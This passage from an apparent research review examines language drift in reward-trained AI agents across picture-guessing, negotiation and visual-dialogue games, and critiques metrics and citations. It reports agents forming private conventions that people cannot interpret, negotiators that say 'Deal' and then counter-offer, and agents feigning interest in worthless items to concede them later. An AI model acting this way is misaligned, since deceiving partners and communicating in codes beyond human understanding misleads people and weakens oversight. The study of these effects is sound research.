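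In one test example the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", although Mike had a hat in both pictures. A person could only guess which picture was meant, but the joint listener picked the target. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, such as that Mike has a yellow hat, or something unrelated, such as that the target has darker pixels. They didn't test which explanation was right, and this is the only example they give.

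A speaker limited to true captions can still share a private code with the listener. Suppose the two sort all English sentences into two groups by an arbitrary rule, such as whether the number of letters is odd or even, and use one group for the darker picture and the other for the lighter one. The speaker then needs only one true caption from the right group. If each caption is equally likely to be in either group, all five of a picture's captions will be in the wrong one only one time in 32. The pair would succeed about 97 percent of the time, and the listener wouldn't need to understand the captions.

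The real pair did not go that far. People scored 81 percent with random captions and should do about as well with captions picked by such a rule. With the most heavily trained speaker they scored 88 percent, so many of the captions it chose must still have been informative through their ordinary meanings.

If people always pick the target when a caption fits only that picture and guess when it fits both, then their 88 percent success rate implies that roughly 24 percent of the captions fitted both, up from 16 percent when neither image network was learning. To reach 96 percent, the joint listener must have picked the target for at least 20 of every 24 ambiguous captions.

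### How much of the gap is drift

Δ, the joint listener's success minus human success, rose by 12 points from the first row to the last. Eight of these points came from the joint listener doing better and four from people doing worse.

The four-point drop is hard to distinguish from chance. If each human figure rests on 400 judgments, as in the main experiment, the standard error of the difference is

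$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{400} + \frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{400}} \approx 0.021,$$

so the 95 percent interval runs from about zero to eight points. The main results give 0.93 instead of 0.92 for what appears to be the same speaker, and with that figure the drop would be five points and just outside the range of chance. The real uncertainty is larger in either case, because the formula treats all judgments as independent and ignores differences between training runs.

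The eight-point rise is too large to be sampling error if it was measured on all 1,000 difficult pairs, but a private convention is only one possible explanation. The image networks had first learned from photographs, and the game used synthetic scenes. A listener whose image network keeps learning may get better at recognizing hats and tents, and so at interpreting the captions.

The middle row is more informative. The listener's image network stayed frozen there, yet joint success still rose by four points when the speaker's image network began to learn. If the speaker had only become better at choosing informative captions, people should have benefited too, but their success fell slightly. That fits a private convention better than improved image recognition, though a two-point shift in the human results in either direction would change this interpretation.

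A Δ of zero also doesn't mean there is no drift, because the joint listeners understand human captions less well than people do. Two speakers in the main experiment could not drift because they picked captions by a fixed rule, yet Δ was −0.07 for the one that picked at random and −0.14 for the one that picked the captions with the least overlap. A better baseline than zero would be the Δ of a speaker that cannot learn, measured with the same kind of listener.

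Human error, by contrast, raises Δ. If judges who would otherwise score 92 percent click at random in one round out of 20, their success drops by about two points and Δ rises by the same amount. This matters less when comparing rows if the judges were equally careful each time.

Even the last speaker was more useful to people than random captions were. Reward training raised human success from 81 to 92 percent when the image networks were frozen, and unfreezing them removed about a third of that gain. The experiment shows that the pair's private understanding grew while people lost part of an earlier improvement, but the pair did not become unintelligible.

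### Literal and intended meaning

Linguists distinguish what a sentence literally says from what the speaker means by it. People go beyond the literal meaning all the time, so a listener that does so hasn't necessarily drifted. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), a study of alerts in a time-critical task, describes this kind of inference with a standard formula:

$$L(p \mid u) \propto S(u \mid p)\, P(p).$$

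$L$ is the probability that a listener who hears the utterance $u$ takes the speaker to mean $p$. It depends on $S$, how likely the speaker is to use $u$ to mean $p$, and on $P$, how likely that meaning was beforehand.

Suppose one picture shows a girl by a pond and the other shows the same scene with a kite. "A girl is standing by the pond" is true of both. But if people mention the kite nine times out of ten when it is there, and always use the plain sentence when it isn't, a listener who hears the plain sentence can pick the picture without the kite and be right 91 percent of the time.

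Pragmatic drift can be understood as a change in $S$ that people don't know about. If the trained speaker sends "Mike has a hat" for the darker picture 95 times out of 100 and for the lighter one five times, its joint listener can learn those habits and succeed 95 percent of the time. A person makes the same kind of inference from experience with other people, so they still assume human habits and succeed 50 percent of the time.

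People don't all draw the same inferences either. In an experiment in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (2026), 285 people read short contexts and chose among a pragmatic reading, a literal one and two distractors. They preferred the pragmatic reading, but the regression implies about 58 literal choices for every 100 pragmatic ones. Some of the literal choices came from a baseline condition where the literal reading was the expected answer. Still, the human success in Δ is an average over readers who may disagree about what a sentence implies.

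*Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) reports that language models struggle with pragmatic cooperation when partners know different things. Under some of its prompts, the model must treat each message as a set of literal propositions. Under others, it must infer more, for example from whether part of the dialogue seems unnecessary. Neither instruction would help with "Mike has a hat", because the reader doesn't know the pair's training history.

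One could argue that pragmatic drift is just semantic drift of whole sentences. If a pair always uses "Mike has a hat" for yellow hats, the sentence has taken on a narrower meaning, as a word can. It stays true only because the experiment allows no false captions. The relabelling argument from the word games then applies to sentences too, except that the speaker can only swap one true caption for another.

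This works less well if the sentence has come to mean "the darker of these two pictures". The same target would then get one caption next to a lighter picture and another next to a darker one, so a dictionary of the pair's language could not define the sentence without mentioning the distractor. Pairing one target with many distractors would show which of the two is happening, but Lazaridou and colleagues report no such test. Either way, it is useful to distinguish false messages from true ones with private meanings, because a grounding probe can catch only the false ones.

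*Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) objects more broadly that research on language models relies on theories built for people and pays too little attention to how people's own language use changes. People could learn a pair's conventions, but they would then no longer be suitable judges of drift.

### When words and actions disagree

Lu and colleagues describe functional drift, in which an agent agrees on a deal and then makes a different trade. One can detect this without a human listener by comparing the agreement in the transcript with the trade that follows.

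They credit the example to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016), but that paper contains no deals or trades. Its agents learned from film subtitles and held open-ended conversations, earning rewards for messages that were coherent, added information and were easy to answer. The citation is probably a mistake. In their follow-up, Lu and colleagues name only syntactic and semantic drift as examples.

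The more likely origin is *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), which Lu and colleagues also cite. In its game, two players divide a few books, hats and balls, each knowing only what the items are worth to itself. They negotiate in English, then each separately enters the division it thinks they agreed on. Lewis and colleagues noticed that their strongest agent often began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated the people it played against.

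*Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (2017), a follow-up to that work, gives the example of a player who is offered two hats and answers "Okay deal, so I get 3 hats". The partner may mistake this new proposal for an acceptance. In the terms of *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), that would be a mistake about illocutionary force, the act a speaker performs with the words.

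This still isn't quite what Lu and colleagues describe, because the partner can read the counter-offer in the message and nobody has traded anything yet. An agent that agreed to one division and then entered another would earn nothing, because both players score zero if their entries conflict.

This behaviour may not be drift. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* reports that it appeared only in agents that used rollouts, a form of planning during the conversation that doesn't change any weights. The agent drafts several messages, simulates how the conversation might continue after each, and sends the one with the best expected reward. Lewis and colleagues suspect that the tactic comes from the human training dialogues, where messages beginning with "I agree" usually come near the end and partners rarely bargain afterwards. A simulated partner that has learned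 this pattern will tend to accept whatever follows "Deal".

### Negotiating with people

Lewis and colleagues first trained their agents to imitate 5,808 human negotiations. They then trained one agent on reward and kept its partner fixed as a copy of the imitation model, because they found that updating both led to "divergence from human language". They don't measure that divergence, but *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) cites their work as a case where utterances become ungrammatical under reward training.

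Lewis and colleagues also returned to imitation after every four reward updates. With both precautions, the agent's perplexity on human messages, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing among, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. They note that even this rise may reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse English.

People then negotiated with the agents, mostly without realizing they were talking to machines. In the table, a failed negotiation scores 0 and the maximum is 10.

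| Agent | Agreement with imitation model | Agreement with people | Agent's score with people | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 87.9% | 76.5% | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Reward training | 89.9% | 67.3% | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Rollouts | 92.9% | 72.1% | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Reward training and rollouts | 94.4% | 57.2% | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The evidence that reward-trained agents outperform imitators against people is mixed. Lewis and colleagues conclude that they do, but with reward training alone, the agent scored higher only in negotiations that ended in a deal, averaging 6.4 points to the imitator's 6.2. Over all negotiations, it scored slightly lower. The follow-up found a clearer benefit, with reward training raising a similar network's score against people from 5.30 to 6.01.

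People scored worst against the agent with both reward training and rollouts, averaging 4.2 points, compared with 6.0 when they negotiated with each other. The agents tended to repeat the same demand in different words, and people often preferred to walk away with nothing, which the fixed partner in training rarely did.

Δ would rise from 11 points for the imitator to 37 for this last agent if it were applied to the agreement rates. But much of that gap has nothing to do with misunderstanding, because someone who walks away from a stubborn opponent may have understood every message. Δ therefore makes sense as a measure of pragmatic drift only when both players want the same outcome, as in the picture game.

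Lewis and colleagues also found agents that feigned interest in worthless items so they could later "concede" them. In one negotiation, an agent with no use for books began by asking for everything except the ball, then settled for the two hats, which were worth all ten of its points. This is deceptive, but it isn't pragmatic drift, because the bluff relies on the partner taking a request as a sign of interest, just as a person would.

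Later work with a larger model casts doubt on whether a partner must stay fixed. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had GPT-3.5 play the same game against itself, trained it on the games with above-average scores, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. Both players changed together, yet the model's score with people rose from 0.8 to 4.9 in the original version of the game. In a cooperative version, where both players earn the sum of their points, it rose from 4.6 to 11.6 out of a possible 19.

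The cooperative game also shows that Δ can mislead even when the players' interests coincide. Before training, the model reached agreement in 6.8 percent of games with itself and 32.7 percent of games with people, who could steer it away from mistakes. After training, it reached agreement in 91.0 percent of games with itself and 64.0 percent of games with people. The gap rose by 53 points, from −26 to +27, which on its own would suggest that the model had drifted badly, even though agreement with people had nearly doubled.

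Some private adaptation is still possible. Liao and colleagues attribute part, but not all, of the remaining gap to human error, since people sometimes didn't read long messages to the end. In the cooperative game, scores with people had also begun to fall before the tenth round. The researchers suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to itself, or that better language models resist the effect.

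Liao and colleagues also checked for something close to functional drift, using GPT-4 to flag messages and proposals that misstated an item's value, asked for items that didn't exist, or contradicted what the players had agreed. The share with any of these faults fell from 27 to 6 percent in the original game and from 24 to 4 percent in the cooperative one. They don't report contradicted agreements separately, but agents in this game have little reason to break an agreement, because mismatched proposals score zero.

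## Guessing an image through dialogue

*Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) introduced a game in which the two agents, unlike rival negotiators, earn the same reward. One agent sees a picture, and the other asks it questions in English and tries to predict the picture. Because both agents speak and listen, this section calls them the answerer and the questioner.

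### Rules and training

Both agents start with a one-sentence caption of the picture. A dialogue has ten rounds, each with one question and one answer. After every round, the questioner predicts the list of numbers that a standard image network computes from the picture. If $y$ is the true list and $\hat{y}_t$ the prediction after round $t$, both agents receive

$$r_t = \lVert y - \hat{y}_{t-1} \rVert^2 - \lVert y - \hat{y}_t \rVert^2,$$

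which is how much the round reduced the squared error. If the error goes from 100 to 80 and then to 90, the rewards are 20 and −10.

Over a whole dialogue, the rewards add up to the total reduction in error. Das and colleagues still update the agents on each round's reward separately, because a single total would not distinguish good exchanges from bad ones. The drawback is that a question gets no credit if it becomes useful only in a later round.

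The agents have to communicate in words. If they could exchange lists of numbers, the answerer could ignore the questions and send $y$.

Before playing the game, the agents learned to imitate human conversations. *Visual Dialog* (2016) introduced the dataset, in which pairs of people discussed a picture that only one of them could see. Das and colleagues used 68,000 pictures, each with ten questions and answers. The questioner learned to produce the human questions and to predict the numbers that represent the picture, while the answerer learned to produce the human answers.

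Das and colleagues switch the agents from imitation to reward gradually, to keep one bad question or answer from suddenly throwing the whole dialogue off course. At first the agents imitate people in the first nine rounds of a dialogue and train for reward only in the last. With each pass through the data, one more round switches to reward, until all ten have.

### Playing without a language

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, ran a similar game without human dialogues. The game uses 64 objects instead of pictures, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. The questioner must identify two of the three properties, such as shape and colour. Each agent sends one symbol per round for two rounds, and the symbols start with no meaning.

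Every pair of agents learned to answer perfectly on the objects it trained with, but the languages differed. When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used a pair of symbols as a code name for each whole object. The agents had no code names for objects they hadn't seen, and got both properties right only 25.6 percent of the time for those objects. The researchers then cut the vocabulary to three symbols for questions and 12 for answers, enough for one per property and one per value. Success on new objects rose to 38.5 percent, although the meaning of an answer still depended on the round as well as the question.

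Symbols got stable meanings only when the researchers limited the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory after each round. The questioner then used "X" only to ask about colour, and the answer "1" to that question always meant blue. With these limits, the two players succeeded on 74.4 percent of new objects. A person would still need a key to read the language, since "X" could just as well have been the question about shape.

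Agents pretrained on human dialogues begin with words that people already understand. But pretraining doesn't impose the restrictions that made Kottur and colleagues' third language orderly. In one later version of the picture game, an answer can have up to nine words from a vocabulary of 8,645, which allows more than $10^{35}$ answers and gives English-speaking agents ample room for code names.

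### Better guesses and more detailed answers

Das and colleagues tested their agents on about 9,500 new pictures, which they ranked by how close each was to the questioner's prediction. After ten rounds of dialogue, the correct picture ranked more than three percentile points higher with reward training than with imitation alone.

The other pairs improved for two or three rounds and then got worse, even though they had more information by then. According to the researchers, they forgot earlier answers and often kept repeating the same exchange. The fully reward-trained pair did not get worse. Its answerer also gave more detail, for example "It is hard to tell but I think it's black", whereas the imitation-only answerer tended to say it couldn't tell. Imitation favours such safe replies because they are reasonably probable after almost any question, but they don't help find the picture.

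To measure answer quality, the researchers gave the answerer human questions with 100 candidate replies each, and recorded where it ranked the human reply. Reward training changed the ranking very little. The best result came from an answerer that kept imitating people while it trained for reward with a fixed questioner. It ranked the human reply 0.7 places higher than the best earlier system did, an improvement of 3 percent.

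People also read the dialogues and tried to find the picture among 16. They needed an average of 3.70 guesses after an imitation-only dialogue and 2.73 after a reward-trained one. Das and colleagues conclude that their agents "do not deviate off English".

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. A reader could find the right picture from "snow two man tree", so the results show that the dialogues had become more informative, but provide little evidence about their grammar. Two later papers on this game even cite the same work as a case in which reward training led agents away from human language.

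### People as questioners

Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, tested whether reward training had made the answerer more useful to people. In their game, GuessWhich, a person sees a caption and a pool of similar pictures, asks nine questions, and picks a picture after each answer. They then click on pictures until they find the right one.

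The researchers collected 560 games, half with the imitation-only answerer and half with the reward-trained one. Players earned a bonus for good guesses. Each player could play at most ten games, because people who learn an agent's habits get better results from it.

People needed an average of 6.86 guesses with the imitation-only answerer and 7.19 with the reward-trained one. The difference was not significant ($p = 0.44$), and the players didn't rate either answerer significantly higher for accuracy, fluency or any of four other qualities. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' table shows the reward-trained answerer doing slightly worse on a second measure, the average of one divided by the number of guesses (0.25 compared with 0.27), although their text says it did better.

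They take this as evidence of a disconnect between progress with other agents and progress with people. The results for network questioners make this disconnect less clear. The table gives the average number of guesses for each combination.

| Questioner | Imitation-only answerer | Reward-trained answerer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Network, imitation only | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Network, reward training | 4.7 | 4.7 |

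With network questioners, changing the answerer saved at most 0.3 guesses, while changing the questioner saved 0.6 to 0.9. Most of the improvement between agents therefore came from the questioner. People took the questioner's place in GuessWhich, so there was little improvement left to carry over.

The experiment was also too small to detect a gain of 0.3 guesses. The reported margins of error imply that, with people, the reward-trained answerer could have been anywhere from about 0.4 guesses better to 1.1 guesses worse.

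Δ could also mislead in this table. People needed 1.3 more guesses than the network questioner when both agents had only learned by imitation, and 2.5 more when both had trained for reward. The gap grew mainly because the network questioner had improved.

### Broken grammar

Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018) reran the original game in *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog* and found clear drift. They report that if two agents train together for too long, their sentences quickly become ungrammatical and meaningless while their predictions improve. In one exchange, an agent asked "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?", and the other's reply began "you couldn't be late teens". The agents seem to have packed several questions or answers into one sentence.

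The researchers compared an ordinary pair with groups in which one agent played with three partners in turn. In the table, the reciprocal rank is an average over all questions, where each question scores 1 if the answerer ranks the human reply first, one half if it ranks it second, and so on. For the last four columns, 61 people ranked the four systems' dialogues on 102 pictures from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

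| Training | Reciprocal rank | Human reply in top ten | Question relevance | Question grammar | Answer relevance | Answer grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.610 | 72.7% | 1.97 | 2.16 | 2.09 | 2.20 |
| Reward, one pair | 0.459 | 72.3% | 3.57 | 3.67 | 3.77 | 3.75 |
| Reward, three answerers | 0.601 | 72.5% | 2.20 | 2.24 | 2.28 | 2.05 |
| Reward, three questioners | 0.590 | 72.6% | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.84 | 1.98 |

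The single pair came last on everything people judged, and its average rank of about 3.7 means that most people put it last on most pictures. Rankings give only the order, so the table doesn't show how bad the English was.

The two automatic measures lead to different conclusions about the same answerer. Its reciprocal rank fell by a quarter, but it ranked the human reply in its top ten almost as often as before, so checking only the top ten would have missed the drift.

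Agents in a group may have drifted less partly because they trained less. When a questioner had three answerers, each answerer took part in about a third of the updates. But the questioner took part in all of them, and its grammar still ranked far better than that of the questioner with one answerer.

Other versions of the game show no such drop in answer quality. Das and colleagues found slight improvements on these measures after reward training. Murahari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Generative Visual Dialog by Answering Diverse Questions*, report a reciprocal rank of 0.46 before and after reward training. They switched only six of the ten rounds to reward and kept imitating people in the rest, which may have helped, but Das and colleagues switched all ten and still saw no drop. Agarwal and colleagues had changed the design of both networks, so it is unclear what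 made their single pair drift so much more.

### Repeated questions

Murahari and colleagues studied a different fault. Their agents often repeated the same question and answer within a dialogue, which adds no information. They measured this by counting the distinct questions in each ten-round dialogue and computing the BLEU overlap between each question and the other nine.

The original method averaged 6.70 different questions after reward training, with an overlap of 0.58. The pair that had only imitated people averaged 6.57, with an overlap of 0.60. Reward training therefore didn't cause the repetition, so the repetition isn't language drift as defined here.

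These counts also don't support the earlier impression that reward-trained agents repeat themselves much less. Das and colleagues formed that impression by reading examples. They also noted that the repeats came further apart, but a count over the whole dialogue doesn't measure their spacing.

In another condition, the researchers penalized the questioner when its internal state changed too little from one round to the next. Combined with reward training, this penalty raised the average number of different questions to 8.19. The number of generated questions not found in the training data rose from 71 to 449. People rated these dialogues as more consistent, fluent and detailed than those of the original method. An earlier form of the penalty had failed because the network learned to flip its state back and forth, and so repeated its questions in alternate rounds.

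To check relevance, Murahari and colleagues measured the probability the questioner assigned to human questions, the reverse likelihood that Lu and colleagues call RealNLL. This score worsened from 9.94 to 10.80 under the penalty with reward training. The researchers call the two scores comparable, but the change suggests that the questioner moved somewhat further from human usage even as people liked its dialogues better. The score is also an indirect test of relevance, since it doesn't involve the questioner's own questions.

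### Questions for new tasks

Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Dialog without Dialog Data*, made the language problem harder by pretraining the questioner on single questions instead of whole dialogues. The questioner then had to learn longer games from task success alone. It chose from a small pool of pictures and was given no caption, because earlier work had suggested a caption leaves little for the dialogue to add. The answerer was a fixed network trained separately to answer questions about pictures.

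They compared three questioners. The first was trained only on the single questions. The second was unrestricted, and all its parts were trained on the game. The third had to choose its question through a limited set of discrete codes, and the part that turned those codes into words stayed frozen. The table covers games with nine pictures and nine rounds. Perplexity is measured with a language model trained on human questions, and relevance is the answerer's own estimate of whether a question fits at least one picture.

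| Pictures | Questioner | Correct guesses | Perplexity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | Single questions only | 18% | 2.72 | 0.77 |
| | Unrestricted | 78% | 40.66 | 0.77 |
| | Restricted | 53% | 2.55 | 0.75 |
| Birds | Single questions only | 36% | 2.56 | 1.00 |
| | Unrestricted | 38% | 20.92 | 0.47 |
| | Restricted | 74% | 2.47 | 1.00 |

On everyday scenes, the unrestricted questioner guessed best but had by far the strangest English. On birds, it had little advantage over the questioner that had never trained on the game. The table gives no scores for the unrestricted questioner before it trained on the game, so part of its high perplexity may come from its different pretraining.

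A fixed answerer didn't prevent this, although in the relabelling argument a listener that can't change keeps words from swapping meanings. The questioner also reads the replies, and it can learn what any reply reveals about the picture. If a garbled question happens to get "yes" for bright pictures and "no" for dark ones, it is useful even though it means nothing in English. Cogswell and colleagues identify the same route to drift, noting that their answerer was often wrong and that its replies could carry information without being intelligible.

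They also had people answer the questions. After four answers, the restricted questioner found the right picture 69 percent of the time, the unrestricted one 45 percent, and the one with no game training 23 percent. These percentages fit 34 of 49 games, 22 of 49 and 11 of 48. If those were the actual counts, the restricted questioner's 24-point advantage over the unrestricted one could be anywhere from about 5 to 44 points, but would be unlikely to be due to chance.

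The result shows that a questioner's gains from task training can carry over to games with human answerers. GuessWhich hadn't tested this, because people had always been the questioners. Most of the gains probably came from better guessing rather than better questions. In a separate comparison with network answerers, averaged over ten versions of the game, the restricted questioner went from 72 to 81 percent correct, while a copy that improved its guessing but kept the original question policy reached 78 percent.

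### Fluent questions about nothing in the pictures

The human tests show that several of the automatic scores in these experiments failed. On everyday scenes, the answerer's relevance scores were as high for the unrestricted questioner's garbled questions as for the others. But when people compared pairs of questions for pools of four pictures, they found the restricted questioner's more relevant in 48 percent of pairs and the unrestricted questioner's in 30 percent, and saw no difference in the rest.

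Low perplexity didn't guarantee relevance either. A variant that used continuous numbers instead of discrete codes had the lowest perplexity, 2.45, but its relevance was only 0.66, compared with 0.89 for the main restricted version. Its questions were typical of what people ask about pictures but often didn't fit the pictures in the pool. In another comparison, unfreezing the part that produces words changed perplexity only from 2.53 to 2.54, but the researchers judged the questions somewhat less understandable.

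Cogswell and colleagues also warn that perplexity can change without drift. A questioner faced with nine bird images has to ask about beaks and wings, and the language model may assign those questions lower probability than questions about everyday scenes.

Diversity is even harder to interpret. Murahari and colleagues treated a larger share of distinct word sequences as a sign of better dialogue. In Cogswell and colleagues' experiments, the unrestricted questioner had 2 to 100 times the diversity of the restricted one, because gibberish rarely repeats. A count of distinct questions is useful only when there is separate evidence that the questions are intelligible.

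### Separating language from vision

This game has no single correct message to compare with. If the caption mentions a girl feeding a duck, the next question could be about her coat, the weather or other people, and these questions would share few words. Word overlap with the question a person asked is therefore almost useless for measuring drift. Ranking candidate replies has a similar weakness, because "yes" and "yes, two of them" may both be right while only one matches the human reply. Das and colleagues think this is probably why their more informative answers barely improved the ranking.

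A grounding probe also has less to test in a dialogue than in a caption, because questions, unlike captions, can't be true or false of a picture, only relevant or irrelevant to it. An answer can be true or false, but a bare "no" has no content without the question before it.

Suppose the questioner asks "Is there a duck?" and the answerer says "no" although there is one. The answerer may have failed to recognize the duck, or it may have learned during the game to use "no" for something else. One wrong answer isn't enough to tell which. Asking the same questions from humans before and after reward training would at least show which mistakes were there before training. Checking whether the answerer makes the same mistake when the question uses a different word would also help.

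The task score also depends on skills other than language. It rises if the questioner asks better questions, but also if it remembers more answers or gets better at turning them into a prediction. A rising score with worsening English is normally the sign of drift, but it could also come from a questioner whose guessing improved while its language simply decayed. Freezing the part that makes the prediction, as Das and colleagues did in one condition, rules out better prediction as an explanation. The object-guessing game simplifies the answers by limiting them to "yes", "no" and "not applicable".

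## Finding an object by yes-or-no questions

*GuessWhat?!* (de Vries, Pietquin and colleagues, 2016) introduced a game in which two players look at the same photograph, but only the answerer knows which object in it is the target. The questioner asks yes-or-no questions about the target and, when ready to guess, sees a list of the objects and picks one.

De Vries and colleagues collected 155,280 games from online workers, with 821,889 questions about 66,537 photographs. Each photograph contained 3 to 20 objects. People found the target in 84.6 percent of all games, or 91 percent of those they finished.

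People asked an average of 5.2 questions per game. A player who could halve the remaining objects with every question would need at most five questions for 20 objects, while one who named them in turn could need 19. As the number of objects grew, the number of questions people asked rose at a rate between those of the two strategies. Each question carried a small penalty to encourage informative questions.

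### Networks that can't see colour

De Vries and colleagues split the game among three networks. The questioner generates each question from the photograph and the dialogue so far, and the answerer replies. The guesser then picks an object based on the finished dialogue.

The best answerer receives only the question, the target's category and the coordinates of a box around the target, without the photograph. Adding the pixels inside the box made it slightly worse. For each object, the guesser also receives only the category and coordinates. These networks can therefore determine whether a target is a dog or is on the left, but they can only guess whether it is brown.

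The answerer gets 21.5 percent of human questions wrong. If its mistakes are independent, only about 30 percent of five-question dialogues contain no wrong answer. Even with human questions and answers, the guesser picks the wrong object 38.7 percent of the time, compared with 9.2 percent for people.

### Reward training

In *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems*, Strub, de Vries and colleagues (2017) first trained all three networks on the human games, then froze the answerer and the guesser and trained the questioner with REINFORCE. The reward was 1 if the guesser picked the target and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for extra questions. A dialogue could have up to eight questions of up to 12 words each.

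Strub and colleagues report success as a percentage of the human rate, which they put at 84.4 percent. The table shows their results on new photographs, converted to the share of games won. Sampling draws each word at random according to its probability, greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, and beam search looks for the most probable whole question.

| How the questioner picks words | Imitation only | After reward training |
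|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 38.0% | 52.3% |
| Greedy | 39.6% | 48.5% |
| Beam search | 44.7% | 44.9% |

Reward training adds 14 points with sampling but almost nothing with beam search. The best result after reward training is about eight points higher than the best result before it. The researchers later revised their figures to 56.5 percent for sampling and 58.4 percent for greedy decoding, so it is unclear which of these two methods does better.

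The questions also became narrower. With sampling, the questioner used 2,893 different words on the test photographs before reward training and 1,194 after. It mostly asked about categories or positions in the picture, and Strub and colleagues point out that the answerer is expected to get these questions right.

The reward-trained questioner also learned to stop after 4.1 questions on average, although the reward did not directly penalize extra questions. Stopping early could earn more reward because each further answer might be wrong and mislead the guesser. The questioner sometimes stopped too soon when the picture contained many objects of the same category.

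### "Is it a cat?" and "is cat?"

Lu and colleagues cite this experiment for their example of structural drift, in which "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". The paper by Strub and colleagues doesn't contain that change. In its one published sample about a cat, the questioner asks "Is it a cat ?" both before and after reward training. The example may be a simplified illustration, or it may come from unpublished dialogues that Strub saw, since he is also an author of the later paper.

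The published samples contain similar shortenings, such as "Is a glove ?", "Is an umbrella ?" and "On a person?" from the reward-trained questioner. Its questions averaged 4.0 tokens, compared with 7.1 for the imitation-only questioner with beam search. But that decrease doesn't measure lost grammar, because a question like "is it left?" is shorter than "is it the one in the middle with the red umbrella?" mostly because it includes less detail.

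People also drop words in this game. One human player asked "First cow near us?", and another asked "Is pancake?" and "Is egg?", so a questioner could have learned the short form by imitation. Showing structural drift would require counting such questions before and after reward training, with the same decoding method. Strub and colleagues don't report a count.

The short form also appears in later work. *Answer-Driven Visual State Estimator for Goal-Oriented Visual Dialogue* (2020) quotes "Is a person?" and "Is a truck?" from its questioner and praises the dialogue as concise. After reward training, this system won 71.3 percent of new games, so the missing "it" evidently doesn't stop the networks from playing well. It wouldn't confuse a person either.

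### Counting repeats and question types

*Beyond task success* (Shekhar, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2018) examined the dialogues themselves. The researchers counted the distinct questions asked across all test games, the games in which a questioner repeated a question word for word, and the questions of each type. They assigned types by keyword, so "is it a vehicle?" counts as a category question and "is it on the left?" as a location question.

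They compared the reward-trained questioner of Strub and colleagues with their own version of the older imitation-only system. They also built a questioner that shares part of its network with the guesser, and trained it by a method they call cooperative learning. The shared part and the guesser learned from games the system had played, while the question-writing part returned repeatedly to training on human questions.

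The table shows their results with eight questions per game. The human figure for repeats comes from a later study, *The Interplay of Task Success and Dialogue Quality* (Testoni and Bernardi, 2021).

| Questioner | Games won | Different questions | Games with a repeat | Category questions | Location questions | Colour questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, imitation only | 40.7% | 1.6% | 93.5% | 49.0% | 47.3% | 2.8% |
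| Older design, reward training | 56.3% | 1.0% | 96.5% | 24.0% | 74.8% | 0.1% |
| Shared network, imitation only | 49.7% | 13.6% | 55.8% | 48.1% | 37.1% | 13.0% |
| Shared network, cooperative learning | 58.4% | 14.2% | 52.2% | 46.5% | 38.5% | 12.5% |
| People | 84.6% | 47.9% | 0.8% | 38.1% | 40.0% | 15.5% |

The reward-trained questioner repeated itself in nearly every game, but the older imitation-only system did so almost as often, so reward training can't be the main cause. In one game with several donuts, the reward-trained questioner established that the target was a donut, then asked "is it in top?" four times in a row. The answer was "yes" each time, and the guesser still picked the wrong donut.

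The eight-question rule probably inflates the repeats. Strub and colleagues' questioner had learned to stop after about four questions, and in Shekhar and colleagues' tests it won 56.2 percent of games with five questions and 56.3 percent with eight. The last three questions barely changed its success rate, so some may just have filled the remaining turns. Longer dialogues also have more chances for a repeat, since eight questions form 28 pairs that could match and five form ten.

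The vocabulary results depend on decoding too. Shekhar and colleagues divided the number of different words by the total number of words and got 0.030 for the older imitation-only system, 0.073 for the reward-trained questioner and 0.731 for people. These must be percentages, since the whole human dataset has only 11,465 different words among almost four million. By this measure reward training widened the vocabulary, but Strub and colleagues found that the vocabulary shrank by more than half when they used sampling both before and after reward training. The results probably differ because the older system in Shekhar and colleagues' comparison chose its words greedily or by beam search, which Strub and colleagues found to give far less variety.

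### An odd figure for the baseline

Shekhar and colleagues use KL divergence to measure how far each system's mix of question types is from the human mix. They report 0.953 for the older imitation-only system and 0.396 for the reward-trained one. The percentages in their table suggest that reward training moved the questions further from what people ask, whereas the reported divergences would mean it moved them closer.

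Let $p_k$ be the share of a questioner's classified questions that belong to type $k$, and $h_k$ the human share, both rescaled to add up to one. The divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, h) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{h_k}.$$

This formula, applied to the published percentages, gives the reported values of 0.396 for the reward-trained questioner and 0.042 for the shared network trained only by imitation. For the older imitation-only system, it gives about 0.16, whereas the published value is 0.953. Unless the percentages are wrong, 0.953 is a mistake, and reward training moved the question types further from the human mix.

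Most of that shift is toward location questions, which rose from 47 to 75 percent. Shekhar and colleagues suggest that this reflects the category and position data given to the answerer and guesser. That is plausible, since a colour question is nearly useless when neither network receives colour information.

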